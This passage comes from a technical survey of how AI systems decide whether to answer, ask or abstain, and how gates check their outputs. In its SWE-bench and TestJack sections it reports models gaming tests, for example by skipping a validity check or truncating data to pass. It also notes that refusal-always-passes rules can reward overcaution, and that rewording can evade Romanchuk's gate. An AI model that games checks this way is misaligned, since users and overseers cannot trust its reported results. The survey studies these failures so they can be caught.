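Unlu built eight sets of four requests like the revenue examples, covering tasks such as scheduling, diagnosing faults from logs and repairing code. Small edits to the request or its circumstances moved it from one state to another. A leading model handled all 32 requests under each of four prompts. The plain prompt asked the model to be a helpful assistant. The second listed the four permitted actions and told the model to choose one. The third also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 for whether the model could complete the request now. The fourth, the Preflight Support Check, replaced the confidence score with its four yes-or-no questions about intent, tools, evidence, and limits on time and resources.

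The percentages below cover the 24 blocked requests.

| Prompt | Acted on a blocked request | Chose the right kind of deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.7% (10 of 24) | 45.8% (11 of 24) |
| Actions and confidence score | 0% | 58.3% (14 of 24) |
| List of actions | 8.3% (2 of 24) | 91.7% (22 of 24) |
| Preflight Support Check | 8.3% (2 of 24) | 91.7% (22 of 24) |

With the confidence score, the model never acted on a blocked request, but it often abstained when it should have asked for something. It was right on all eight unsupported requests but only six of the other 16. A low score can show that something is wrong without showing whether the user, a tool or the evidence could fix it.

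The four questions did no better than the list of actions, which suggests that the model mainly needed to see its options. However, neither error under the Preflight Support Check is a clear mistake. In one, the model corrected a false premise when the labelled action was to abstain. In the other, it chose a cautious default for how code should treat empty input when the labelled action was to ask a question. Unlu accepts that a reasonable engineer might have chosen the same default.

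Unlu also removed parts of the Preflight Support Check. Without the question about tools and the option to request them, the model abstained on all eight support-blocked requests, and the share of correct deferrals fell to 58.3 percent. Without the question about evidence and the option to abstain, it acted on 37.5 percent of blocked requests. Each test removed an action along with a question, so the experiment cannot establish Unlu's conclusion that each question is necessary. A model that can't request tools will get every support-blocked request wrong, whatever questions it answers first. The model abstained when it couldn't request tools but answered when it couldn't abstain, so a developer who shortens the list of actions should keep abstention on it.

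The test covers only one model. Because the correct labels were in the same session, Unlu treats the results for the structured prompts as upper bounds. A program classified the replies to the plain prompt by looking for certain words, so a reply containing "which" could count as a request for clarification even if it gave an answer. The results are a good reason to give a model named alternatives to answering, but they don't show how often a model will choose correctly in use.

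### Clarify or abstain?

Asking the user for a detail only helps if the system can answer once it has the reply. Baan and colleagues list four conditions that make clarification worthwhile:

- a direct answer would have been wrong;
- the clarifying question is relevant, and the user can answer it;
- the model could not have given the correct answer without the user's reply;
- the model has the facts to answer the clarified question.

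The last condition often fails. When the researchers replaced ambiguous questions with clear versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1 to 68.7 percent, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 33.1 to 33.7 percent. Asking users which meaning they intended would usually waste their time, so Qwen3-8B would do better to abstain or search for the answer.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on how many valid answers the model can give. The model should abstain if it has none, answer if it has one, and ask for clarification if it has several. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model with information about both films should ask which one the user means.

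Their method, CircleClar, estimates the number of answers in three steps. It first prompts the model several times to list plausible answers. For each answer, the model then writes a clearer version of the question that should lead only to that answer, for example by naming the 1967 film. Finally, the model answers the clearer version several times, and the method keeps the original answer if the model repeats it often enough. In most tests on factual questions, this led to better choices among answering, asking and abstaining than prompting the model to choose directly. Stating the rule in the prompt helped little.

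That last result seems to conflict with Unlu's, where a list of actions was enough, but the difference probably lies in the questions. The revenue table shows that "revenue" has two meanings, whereas nothing in the question about the snake shows that there are two films. A prompt can more easily draw a model's attention to an ambiguity visible in the input than make it check for meanings that depend on facts about the world.

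The rule is weakest when the model has only one of the correct answers. A model with information about only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson", even if the person meant the 1967 film. Stating the assumption, as in "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson", largely solves this problem. The rule can also fail if the model has wrongly learned that Curie won a third prize in 1921, because the model may give that date consistently enough to pass the check. Tang, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge this problem for factual errors in general.

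Models can also invent ambiguities. Baan and colleagues had each model write ten answers to a question, then showed it those answers and told it to answer, ask for clarification or abstain. When the answers named different actors, the model sometimes invented other adaptations of a film to explain the conflict, and asked the user about them. Questions that models chose to clarify were only about 2 to 10 percentage points more likely to be ambiguous than those they answered directly.

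Corrections carry a similar risk, since a model can correctly reject a false premise but replace it with another error, as in Wagner's experiment. A system should correct a premise only when it has a source for the correction. Without one, a reply such as "I couldn't find any record of a third prize" is safer than a confident denial and more useful than a refusal.

### Gaps that appear during the work

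All the responses so far work only if the system can find the problem before it starts. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for coding agents from Scale AI in which this is often impossible. The researchers inserted three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks, such as missing values, ambiguous terms and contradictory instructions. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races without a definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing information only if a question targets one of the gaps.

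When the researchers supplied all the missing information in advance, four leading models solved between 75 and 89 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to decide for themselves when to ask, the share fell to between 4 and 24 percent. The drop is this large partly because a task has several gaps and the agent must resolve them all. The researchers also excluded gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, so the figures don't show how often guessing fails in ordinary work.

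In a further experiment on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61 percent of the gaps when it could inspect the database and related documents, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. It still found contradictions fairly well without access, since conflicting statements often appear in the description. Most of the other gaps became visible only once the agent had seen the data. A preflight gate that reads only the initial request would miss many of them, so an agent needs further checks as it works, especially before actions it cannot undo.

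The April results no longer describe the best models. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. These scores aren't directly comparable with April's, because Claude Opus 4.6 is now listed at 38.3, up from 24. But the leading models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the current leaderboard, so they have become much better at finding and resolving gaps during a task.

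### The cost of asking too often

An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, but its users would soon stop replying. HiL-Bench discourages this with a score called Ask-F1. Precision P is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall R is the share of gaps that it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. Among the models tested in April, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, and 36 percent of them were relevant. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only one question per task and found 14 percent of the gaps.

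Developers can make an agent ask more questions, but the same instruction works differently on different systems. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told coding agents that they "MUST ask" and would fail the task otherwise. Codex, running GPT-5.5, increased its questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 7 percent to 53 percent. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and solved 12 percent of the tasks. It responded better when the researchers removed its permission to infer answers from existing code, a change that made little difference to Codex.

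Every gap in HiL-Bench is essential to the task. In ordinary work, many missing details make no difference, so a relevant question can still be a waste of time. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure whether a question is worth asking by its effect on the decision. Their 43 planning tasks include delivery routes and staff schedules, and some of the facts are available only from a person. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. The value of learning whether a fact holds is then

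Δ = min over plans x of max(loss of x if the fact holds, loss of x if it doesn't)

If one plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. In one task, an agent has to choose a recipe for sweets without knowing the current price of glucose syrup. The true price lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price wouldn't improve the decision.

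The researchers paired many of the facts that mattered with similar ones that didn't, such as the return times of two different vehicles. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered before submitting a plan, and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't. On a group of 17 large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions each time but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered. It chose its questions poorly, so a higher limit on questions would probably have helped little.

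The same reasoning applies to ordinary questions. Let S be the chance that the best immediate answer serves the person, r the chance that asking leads to an answer that does, and c the cost of the interruption on the same scale. The system should ask when

r − c > S

In the earlier example of the two Cambridges, a single number scored at most 0.5, while asking scores 0.8 with r = 0.9 and c = 0.1. An answer that gives the number of universities in each city scores close to 1, so it is better than both. Asking becomes the better choice when there are too many readings to list or a wrong guess would lead to a harmful action.

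Experiments with simulated users may overestimate r. In the planning study, 19 people and an ordinary language model each played the part of someone with the missing facts. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of the model's. People often reply "that's wrong" without explaining why. A system that relies on clarification therefore has to handle incomplete replies, and abstain if a second question doesn't help.

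### Answering with less trust

A system can also answer the question but report less trust in the answer. HOMEPOT's *Trust & Validation Gates* documents this approach in software that helps technicians diagnose faults in computer equipment. Before a question reaches the language model, three gates check the data the answer will be based on. The first gate to fail sets a mode that limits the trust score.

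| Result of the checks | What the system may give the technician | Highest trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Gate A fails: the database is unavailable or has the wrong structure | Raw status only, with no text from the model | 0 |
| Gate B fails: the measurements are incomplete, outdated or impossible | An analysis labelled as limited in trust | 0.5 |
| Gate C fails: the material for the prompt is malformed or too long | A cautious summary without recommendations | 0.75 |
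| All gates pass | A full answer with recommendations | 1 |

For example, gate B fails if the latest measurement is more than five minutes old or a processor's recorded load is above 100 percent. The system then also withholds its automatic failure predictions, because they depend on the same unreliable data. It runs gate C again after adding any predictions to the prompt, since they could make the prompt too long. The technician sees the trust score above the answer and can open a list of the checks behind it.

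This is a sensible compromise when partial information is useful and a trained person makes the final decision. A technician with a broken machine may prefer an analysis of ten-minute-old data to none. But the limits are initial settings that HOMEPOT has not yet calibrated against real use, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the answer has a 50 percent chance of being correct. The gates also check only the data, not the question. If the only problem was that the newest measurement was six minutes old, a question about last week's failure would get the same limit of 0.5 as one about the machine's current state.

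## What makes an output admissible?

A postflight gate needs a standard for which outputs may leave the system. Developers use "admissible" for at least five standards, and one output can meet some and fail others.

Suppose a company gives parental leave only to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. An employee asks the company's assistant whether she can take leave. The system gives the model her staff record, which lists her as full-time with 18 months of service but marks her hours as "unconfirmed". In fact, she moved to part-time work last month. The model writes `{"topic": "parental leave", "answer": "You are eligible."}`.

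| Standard | Condition for release | This output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct form | The output has the required format | Passes: it is valid JSON with both fields |
| Agreement with a written policy | The output follows the rules, given the recorded facts | Passes: the recorded hours and service meet the rule |
| Support by the evidence supplied | The evidence backs every claim | Passes: the record lists both facts the rule needs |
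| Correctness | The output is true | Fails: she works part-time |
| Fit between assertion and grounding | The wording is no firmer than the evidence allows | Fails: the answer is unqualified, but her hours are unconfirmed |

"If you still work full-time, you are eligible" would pass all five standards. The last one matters because a model can drop a qualification that its source contains. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes a check for this in AI agents with long-term memory. The check examines each proposition before release.

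A gate cannot directly check whether an output is correct. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) states the reason as an axiom that a system must make the same decision in any two possible worlds that produce the same question and evidence. The employee's record would look the same if she still worked full-time, so the gate has to treat both cases alike unless it gets more evidence. Developers can still use correctness to test a gate on questions whose answers they already have.

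*Knowledization* (2026) uses "admissible" in another technical sense. A claim is admissible if it has the same truth value in all situations that look the same in the available observations. If staff records show only the year someone joined, "She joined before 2025" is admissible, but "She joined in March 2025" is not, because the records don't show the month. A false claim can be admissible in this sense, because the observations only have to be enough to determine whether it is true.

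### Accept or reject

The simplest formal version of a postflight gate, which Kuamr and colleagues use for guardrails, is a function from the set of outputs Y to two values:

π: Y → {0, 1}

As before, 1 means release and 0 means rejection. The false-pass rate is the share of inadmissible outputs that the gate releases, and the false-block rate is the share of admissible outputs that it rejects.

The definition sets no standard for what a gate should accept, so a gate that accepts everything fits it, as does one that rejects everything. Neither error rate can be calculated until someone decides which outputs are inadmissible. For example, accepting the parental-leave answer is correct if the gate is meant to enforce form, but it is a false pass if the gate is meant to enforce truth.

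Because π depends only on the output, it gives the same result for "1911" whether the person asked about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize or her third. A check on form can use the output alone, but a check on support also needs the question and the evidence, which is why post(x, y) includes x.

Two values may also be too few. *Governed Release Architecture for Controlled Excellence (GRACE)* proposes six outcomes: approval, qualified approval, revision, a request for clarification, deferral and rejection. Revision would suit the parental-leave answer, which only needs a condition added. But the evidence for the design comes from a small pilot with one small model.

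### Romanchuk's framework

*Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026) gives detailed rules for matching a statement's wording to its grounding. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Romanchuk, an independent researcher, submitted it on 6 January 2026, and it expired on 10 July. The draft is one person's proposal, not a standard, and reports no experiments.

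Romanchuk argues that a system often has no way to verify whether a statement is true, and that asking another model to judge it is circular. The framework therefore looks only at the form of the statement and the quality of the evidence. It has four types of statement:

- assertive, a recommendation or judgement without conditions ("Task X should be prioritized");
- conditional, a recommendation with stated conditions;
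- refusal, an admission that the agent cannot determine the answer;
- descriptive, a report of a fact without a recommendation ("Task X blocks Task Y").

A program determines a statement's type by looking for certain phrases in the first sentence or paragraph. It looks first for refusals ("cannot determine"), then for goals ("if your goal is"), which make a statement conditional. It then looks for recommendations ("should", "must"), other conditions ("if", "unless") and factual phrases ("has status"). A statement with none of these phrases counts as assertive, so vague wording doesn't exempt it from the rules.

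Each piece of evidence is either factual, such as a database record, or contextual, such as the user's goals. It also has a status (observed, confirmed, hypothesized or inferred) and a confidence between 0 and 1. Observed or confirmed evidence with high confidence is strong, and the rest is weak. Romanchuk suggests 0.7 as a possible threshold for high confidence. The draft's formula counts only confirmed evidence as strong, but its text and examples include observed evidence too.

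The factual evidence as a whole is as strong as its strongest piece, and the same is true of the contextual evidence. The two strengths together determine which types of statement the agent may make.

| Factual evidence | Contextual evidence | Permitted types |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong or none | Assertive, conditional, refusal |
| Strong | Weak | Conditional, refusal |
| Weak | Strong, weak or none | Conditional, refusal |
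| None | Strong, weak or none | Refusal |

The program then applies four rules in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits:

1. Accept any refusal.
2. Reject an assertive statement if the evidence doesn't permit one.
3. Accept a conditional statement if it states its conditions.
4. Reject a recommendation that has no evidence at all.

If none of these rules applies, the program accepts assertive statements that the evidence permits and descriptive statements that have some factual evidence.

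In Romanchuk's main example, an agent has strong factual evidence (a response from a project database, with a confidence of 1.0) but weak contextual evidence (a guess about what the user wants, with a confidence of 0.5). The agent is therefore not allowed to make assertive statements. "Task X should be prioritized" fails under rule 2, but "If revenue impact is critical, Task X should be prioritized" passes under rule 3. This is sensible because a database can show which task blocks another but not what the user cares about.

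However, a program that followed the draft literally would reject the conditional version too. It checks for "should" before it checks for a plain "if", and "if revenue impact is critical" is not one of the listed goal phrases. The example works only if the developer counts that phrase as a goal. Romanchuk presents the lists as examples, so a developer may extend them, but then two systems that follow the draft can give different results for the same sentence.

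### Gaps in the framework

A false statement passes if the evidence for it is strong. If the project database wrongly records that Task X blocks Task Y, the agent may repeat the error. Any gate that accepts its evidence without checking it has this problem. The admission test in *H-CRSPV* (2026), another system for controlling releases, also doesn't depend on whether the evidence is true. But the system can make a doubtful claim provisional, so that other programs can't use it and it can still be challenged.

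A more serious gap is that no step checks whether the evidence is relevant to the statement. Suppose the only evidence is a confirmed record of an office's opening hours. "Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize in 1921" contains none of the listed phrases, so the framework classifies it as assertive and permits it because there is strong factual evidence. A developer could supply only relevant evidence, but then the hardest part of the check would happen outside the framework.

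The rules are also stricter about recommendations than about facts. Suppose another model guesses that Task X blocks Task Y, and the system stores the guess as an inferred fact. The evidence is weak, but the agent may still say that X blocks Y without qualification, because a descriptive statement needs only some factual evidence.

Conditional statements pass almost unchecked, because rule 3 comes before rule 4 and doesn't use the table. "If you want to raise revenue, dismiss the sales team" passes with no evidence, although the table allows only a refusal in that case. Applying the table to conditional statements would fix this.

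Removing evidence can make a statement admissible. In the main example, deleting the guess about the user's intent leaves only strong factual evidence, so "Task X should be prioritized" passes. Romanchuk mentions this form of manipulation and requires systems to authenticate their sources. But authenticating the supplied evidence doesn't show whether any was left out.

Because the program classifies statements by their wording, rewording a statement can change the result. "Funding for Task Y is insufficient, so cancel it" counts as a refusal because it contains the word "insufficient", so it passes without evidence. A recommendation placed after the first paragraph doesn't affect the classification. Training a model to pass the gate would reward this kind of phrasing. A language model might classify statements more accurately, but Romanchuk rules out any random component so that the same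 input always gives the same result.

A refusal always passes, so a system that refuses every request is fully admissible. Romanchuk accepts this and leaves developers to limit excessive refusals.

The draft's general reply is that admissibility is "necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness". This fairly answers the objections about false statements and constant refusals, since Romanchuk never claims the framework ensures truth or usefulness. It doesn't answer the objections that wording and missing evidence let statements avoid the requirement the framework is meant to enforce. It is also doubtful that admissibility is necessary, because the rules, read literally, reject a conditional recommendation that Romanchuk considers reasonable.

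The most useful part of the framework is how it handles the source of evidence. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) divides an agent's tools into observers, such as sensors and databases; computations, such as sorting; and generators, such as language models. If an agent calls a "risk expert" tool that is really another language model and receives the reply "High risk", common agent software stores the reply as an observation, although it is only a model's guess. The draft requires such replies to be labelled as inferred. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, likewise bases trust on the source of the evidence and not on how the model describes it.

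Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that this kind of checking would remain unsound even with a better model. This follows from their definition of justification, under which only new observations or externally validated rules of inference can strengthen a claim. However, if a developer has found that a second model judges 95 percent of similar known cases correctly, its approval is some evidence that a claim is true, even though it adds no new observation.

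### Support for each claim

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do compare the content of an output with a reference. They call an output y correct if the reference y* entails it, meaning that y must be true if y* is:

y* ⇒ y

A system can make an output correct by removing details, because vaguer statements are easier to support. If the reference is "Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky", "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct, and so is "Lincoln was born in the United States". Conformal factuality removes details by splitting the output into separate claims, scoring each one and deleting those with low scores. For example, deleting "born in Idaho" from a sentence about Lincoln can leave a correct statement that he was the 16th president.

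Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's short biographies of various people. It raised the share with no unsupported claims from less than a third to about 80 percent, while keeping about half of the claims. (A threshold set on labelled examples provides a statistical guarantee, which a later section explains.)

The choice of reference, y*, determines which standard the method enforces. If y* is a set of documents given to the model, the standard is support by those documents. This would catch the claim about Curie's third prize in the earlier example, because an office's opening hours don't entail it. Mohri and Hashimoto also suggest using "all facts accessible via Google" as the reference, which makes the standard much closer to correctness.

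Requiring strict entailment also catches many assertions that go beyond their grounding. "She probably works full-time" entails neither "She works full-time" nor "She is eligible", but it does entail "She is probably full-time". Recommendations are harder to check. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the subjective ones as supported. Under that convention, "Task X should be prioritized" could pass as subjective, whereas Romanchuk's framework would stop it when the user's goals are uncertain.

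Their labels also treat an unverifiable claim the same as a false one. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* distinguishes the two, arguing that reliable evidence against a claim should count for more than a lack of evidence, especially when the available sources cover little of the subject. If a short biography of Curie doesn't mention one of her honorary degrees, that is little reason to think she never received it. A gate could qualify such a claim and delete only claims that the evidence contradicts.

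Judging each claim separately works less well for reasoning. If the system deletes "x = 3" from a solution and keeps "so 2x = 6", the remaining claim is true but no longer follows from the rest of the solution. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to reasoning to address this problem.

As with refusals in Romanchuk's framework, an answer with no claims left always passes. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, separate these empty answers from useful ones. Let N be the event that at least one claim remains, and S the event that every remaining claim has support. Then

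P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(S | N)

In one test, GPT-6 Luna answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, using retrieved documents. At the filter's strictest setting, only 17.2 percent of the answers still contained a claim, and 89.1 percent of those were fully supported. Because the formula counts answers without claims as fully supported, about 98 percent of all answers qualify. But only about 15 percent of the questions received a supported answer with any content, compared with 65 percent without the filter. The test used only 60 questions, and the same model wrote the answers and judged whether they had support.

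### Policies in formal logic

A developer can also translate a written policy into logical rules and check whether an output agrees with them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, documentation from Amazon's cloud computing business, gives this rule for parental leave:

(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they are eligible for parental leave, and the model says yes. Language models translate the question into the premises isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the answer into the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A logic program then checks the claim against the leave rules and returns "valid". If the model had said no, the result would be "invalid". Other results include "satisfiable", when the claim could be true or false under the rules, and "impossible", when the premises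 or the rules contradict each other.

The logic is exact, so small omissions matter. If an employee has worked for only six months and the model still says she is eligible, this rule returns "satisfiable", not "invalid". The rule states who is eligible but not that everyone else is ineligible. To reject the answer, the developer also has to write the rule in the other direction:

eligibleForParentalLeave ⇒ (isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12)

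The variables need careful descriptions too. AWS recommends specifying that tenureMonths counts complete months and that two years means 24, so that the language models translate people's words correctly. The checks don't cover anything without a variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake.

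A rule that is missing from the formal policy has no effect, even if it appears in the original document. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore recommends checking any translation to confirm that each relevant requirement has at least one formal rule that represents it, and that the source text justifies each formal rule.

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) compared logical rules with giving the written policy directly to a language model. The study used the rules to produce answers, not to check them, but its results help show which policies are suited to being written as logical rules. On airline baggage fees, three large open models reached 94 to 100 percent accuracy with logical rules and at most 38 percent without them. On judging whether workplace situations were safe under a personnel policy, logical rules brought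 no consistent gain. Such policies depend on judgements that the language model has to make before the rules can be applied.

In Nair and colleagues' income tax results, all four models reached exactly 31 percent accuracy with logical rules, although the largest had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. They all used the same translated policy, so gaps in the translation probably limited their accuracy. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations are incomplete.

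Writing a policy in logic can also reveal decisions that nobody has made. For 94 of the 300 baggage questions, the rules allowed more than one fee because they didn't specify which of a passenger's bags was free. The researchers added a rule that chose the cheapest option. A different choice would have made some of the same answers inadmissible.

### What someone has to write down in advance

| Standard | What the developer needs before the gate can run |
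|---|---|
| Correct form | A precise description of the format, such as the required fields and their types |
| Agreement with a written policy | The rules, their exceptions and a definition of every term in them |
| Support by the evidence supplied | A list of acceptable sources, a definition of "supports" and a rule for claims the sources don't mention |
| Correctness | Correct answers to a set of test questions, since the gate has none for new ones |
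| Fit between assertion and grounding | A way to classify wording, a way to grade evidence and a table of permitted combinations |

A format is usually the easiest to write down, because the program that receives the output already depends on it. Policies take more work, but they often exist in some form, and the people responsible for them can settle unclear cases. Support is harder to define because the definition has to cover any claim a model might make. The conformal method works with any definition of entailment that someone can apply consistently when labelling examples, so its guarantee is only as meaningful as those labels.

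Refusals and empty answers can satisfy rules about support and wording, so a developer also has to specify when they count as failures. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called sufficient correctness, which tests whether an output contains enough correct information to answer the question. Under this measure, an empty answer fails when the reference contains the answer. Withholding everything about parental leave would therefore fail if the staff record were complete and confirmed, but could be reasonable if the record were missing.

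## How is an output checked after generation?

After a developer chooses a standard for release, the postflight gate needs a procedure for applying it. Mechanical procedures give the same result every time but test only narrow properties. A developer can use a language model to test almost any property, but the model will make mistakes of its own.

| Check | Steps | What a pass establishes | Typical false pass |
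|---|---|---|---|
| Schema or grammar | Parse the output and compare its fields and types with a description | Another program can read it | A valid record with a wrong value |
| Recomputation or execution | Redo the calculation, run tests or check a proof | The result agrees with that calculation, those tests or that formal statement | A program that fails in a case nobody tested |
| Source matching | Find each quotation in its source, then judge whether it supports the claim | The quoted words exist and a judge thinks they support the claim | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim |
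| Second model as judge | Give a model the output, the rules and any evidence, and ask for a verdict | One model found no fault | A mistake that the judge makes too |
| Confidence or consistency | Read the token probabilities, or compare several answers to the same question | The model would probably give the same answer again | A mistake that the model makes every time |

### Checking the form

Leading models now rarely fail a schema check. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting structured data, reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the required schema in more than 98 percent of cases. Very large schemas are an exception. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that none of the leading models it tested produced valid output for a financial report with 369 fields.

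The values in an output are much less reliable than its form. Annotators for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* reviewed 100 model-written drafts that all followed their schemas, and changed 272 of the 858 values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the best accuracy was 83.0 percent for values extracted from text and 23.7 percent for those extracted from audio. A stricter schema helps a little. A schema that requires the year of a Nobel Prize to be 1901 or later will reject "1821" as the date of a nonexistent third prize for Marie Curie, but it will accept "1921".

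### Recomputing and running the result

A gate can repeat a calculation or substitute a proposed solution back into an equation. These checks catch arithmetic errors but not faults in the question. Repeating the calculation would confirm GPT-4's F1 score in the earlier classifier example, even though the figures in that question contradict each other.

For code, the usual check is to run tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a report of a problem in a real Python project and tests the model's repair. At least one test must fail before the repair and pass after it. Other tests, where available, check that existing features still work. A postflight gate for a coding system can run the same kinds of tests.

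Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that three coding tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by professional developers. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 percent of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed, which lowered the share of tasks solved by 4.5 percentage points on average.

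Even a project's full set of tests misses some errors. Wang, Pradel and Liu had a language model write further tests to find cases where a patch and the developers' own repair behaved differently. It found such cases for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. A task may allow several behaviours, so a difference isn't always a mistake, but the researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6 percent certainly wrong. Together, the two weaknesses inflated the tools' results by about six percentage points.

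One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2) with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The patch removed the message by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. It passed because the benchmark's tests included no point with an imaginary coordinate.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, audited 4,487 attempts by newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. Their method, TestJack, works in four steps:

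1. An AI agent divides the task description into separate requirements.
2. It looks for requirements that the existing tests don't cover and the attempt may violate.
3. It writes a test for each suspected fault, and keeps the test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes and the attempt fails.
4. Another agent reads the task description and rejects tests for behaviour that the task never requested.

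TestJack refuted 1,545 of the passing attempts, or 34.4 percent, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 percent. In one case, the official test checked that one piece of compressed data was shorter than another. The model's program passed by cutting off the end of the data, which made the data unreadable.

The 34.4 percent mostly reflects one benchmark, DeepSWE, which accounts for 80 percent of the refuted attempts. The audit refuted 43.5 percent of DeepSWE's passing attempts, compared with 7.6 percent for SWE-bench Verified. The result also depends on how the task descriptions are interpreted. A version of TestJack that saves work by reusing each new test on every attempt at the same task refuted nearly 50 percent more attempts than the full audit on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit had refuted only about half of the attempts this version rejected. Yao and colleagues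 attribute the disagreement mainly to vague descriptions. Because TestJack needs a reference solution, a gate can't use it on new work, but developers can use it to find gaps in their tests.

Proof checkers have a similar limit. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a pass leaves very little doubt that the formal statement is true. Lean cannot determine whether that statement is what the person meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. A faithful translation into Lean states that there is some point x where the function's value is at least as high as its value at every point y. A faulty one states that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high. The faulty version is trivially true, since x can be y itself, so Lean would accept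 a very short proof of it.

Such mistranslations are common. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7 percent also passed review by two model judges that compared their meaning with the original statements. The judges wrongly rejected some faithful translations, so the true gap is probably smaller.

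### Matching quotations and claims to sources

A program can check whether a quotation appears word for word in a source, but a person or a model has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which evaluates answers to clinical questions, uses exact text matching for the quotations and a language model to assess support. A genuine sentence about Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize would pass the text match but would not support a claim about a third prize. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a similar difference in legal work, where a database search often exposes an invented court case, but models accept citations that give the right case and the wrong page.

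Judgements of support vary with the checker. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, applied several checkers to the same cited answers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18 percent, depending on the checker's strictness. The checkers largely agreed on which citations had support but not on which to flag, so replacing the checking model can change which answers a gate blocks.

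*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool of the same name that leaves less to a model's judgement. The tool is for exploring disputes, such as *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball. A symbolic engine, a program that applies explicit rules, calculates whether each conclusion is accepted, rejected or undecided. A language model then answers questions using the case documents and the engine's results.

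Before showing an answer, the server checks every citation against the document collection and every quotation against the exact passages it gave the model. If a draft fails, the server returns it to the model once with a description of the problem. If the second draft also fails, the user sees a short notice instead. Passing these checks guarantees that the quotations are accurate, but not that the model's explanation follows from them.

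The engine's results provide a separate check on an answer. In the baseball case, the engine rejects the conclusion that Popov has possession of the ball, so an answer that reports this conclusion as accepted is wrong even if its quotations are perfect. Bowers and colleagues offer a model to users only if the results it reports match the engine's every time in repeated runs. The checks they describe for live answers cover only citations and quotations, so a misreported result could still reach users. However, users can compare the answer with the engine's own labels, which appear on the same screen and don't come from the language model.

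### A second model as judge

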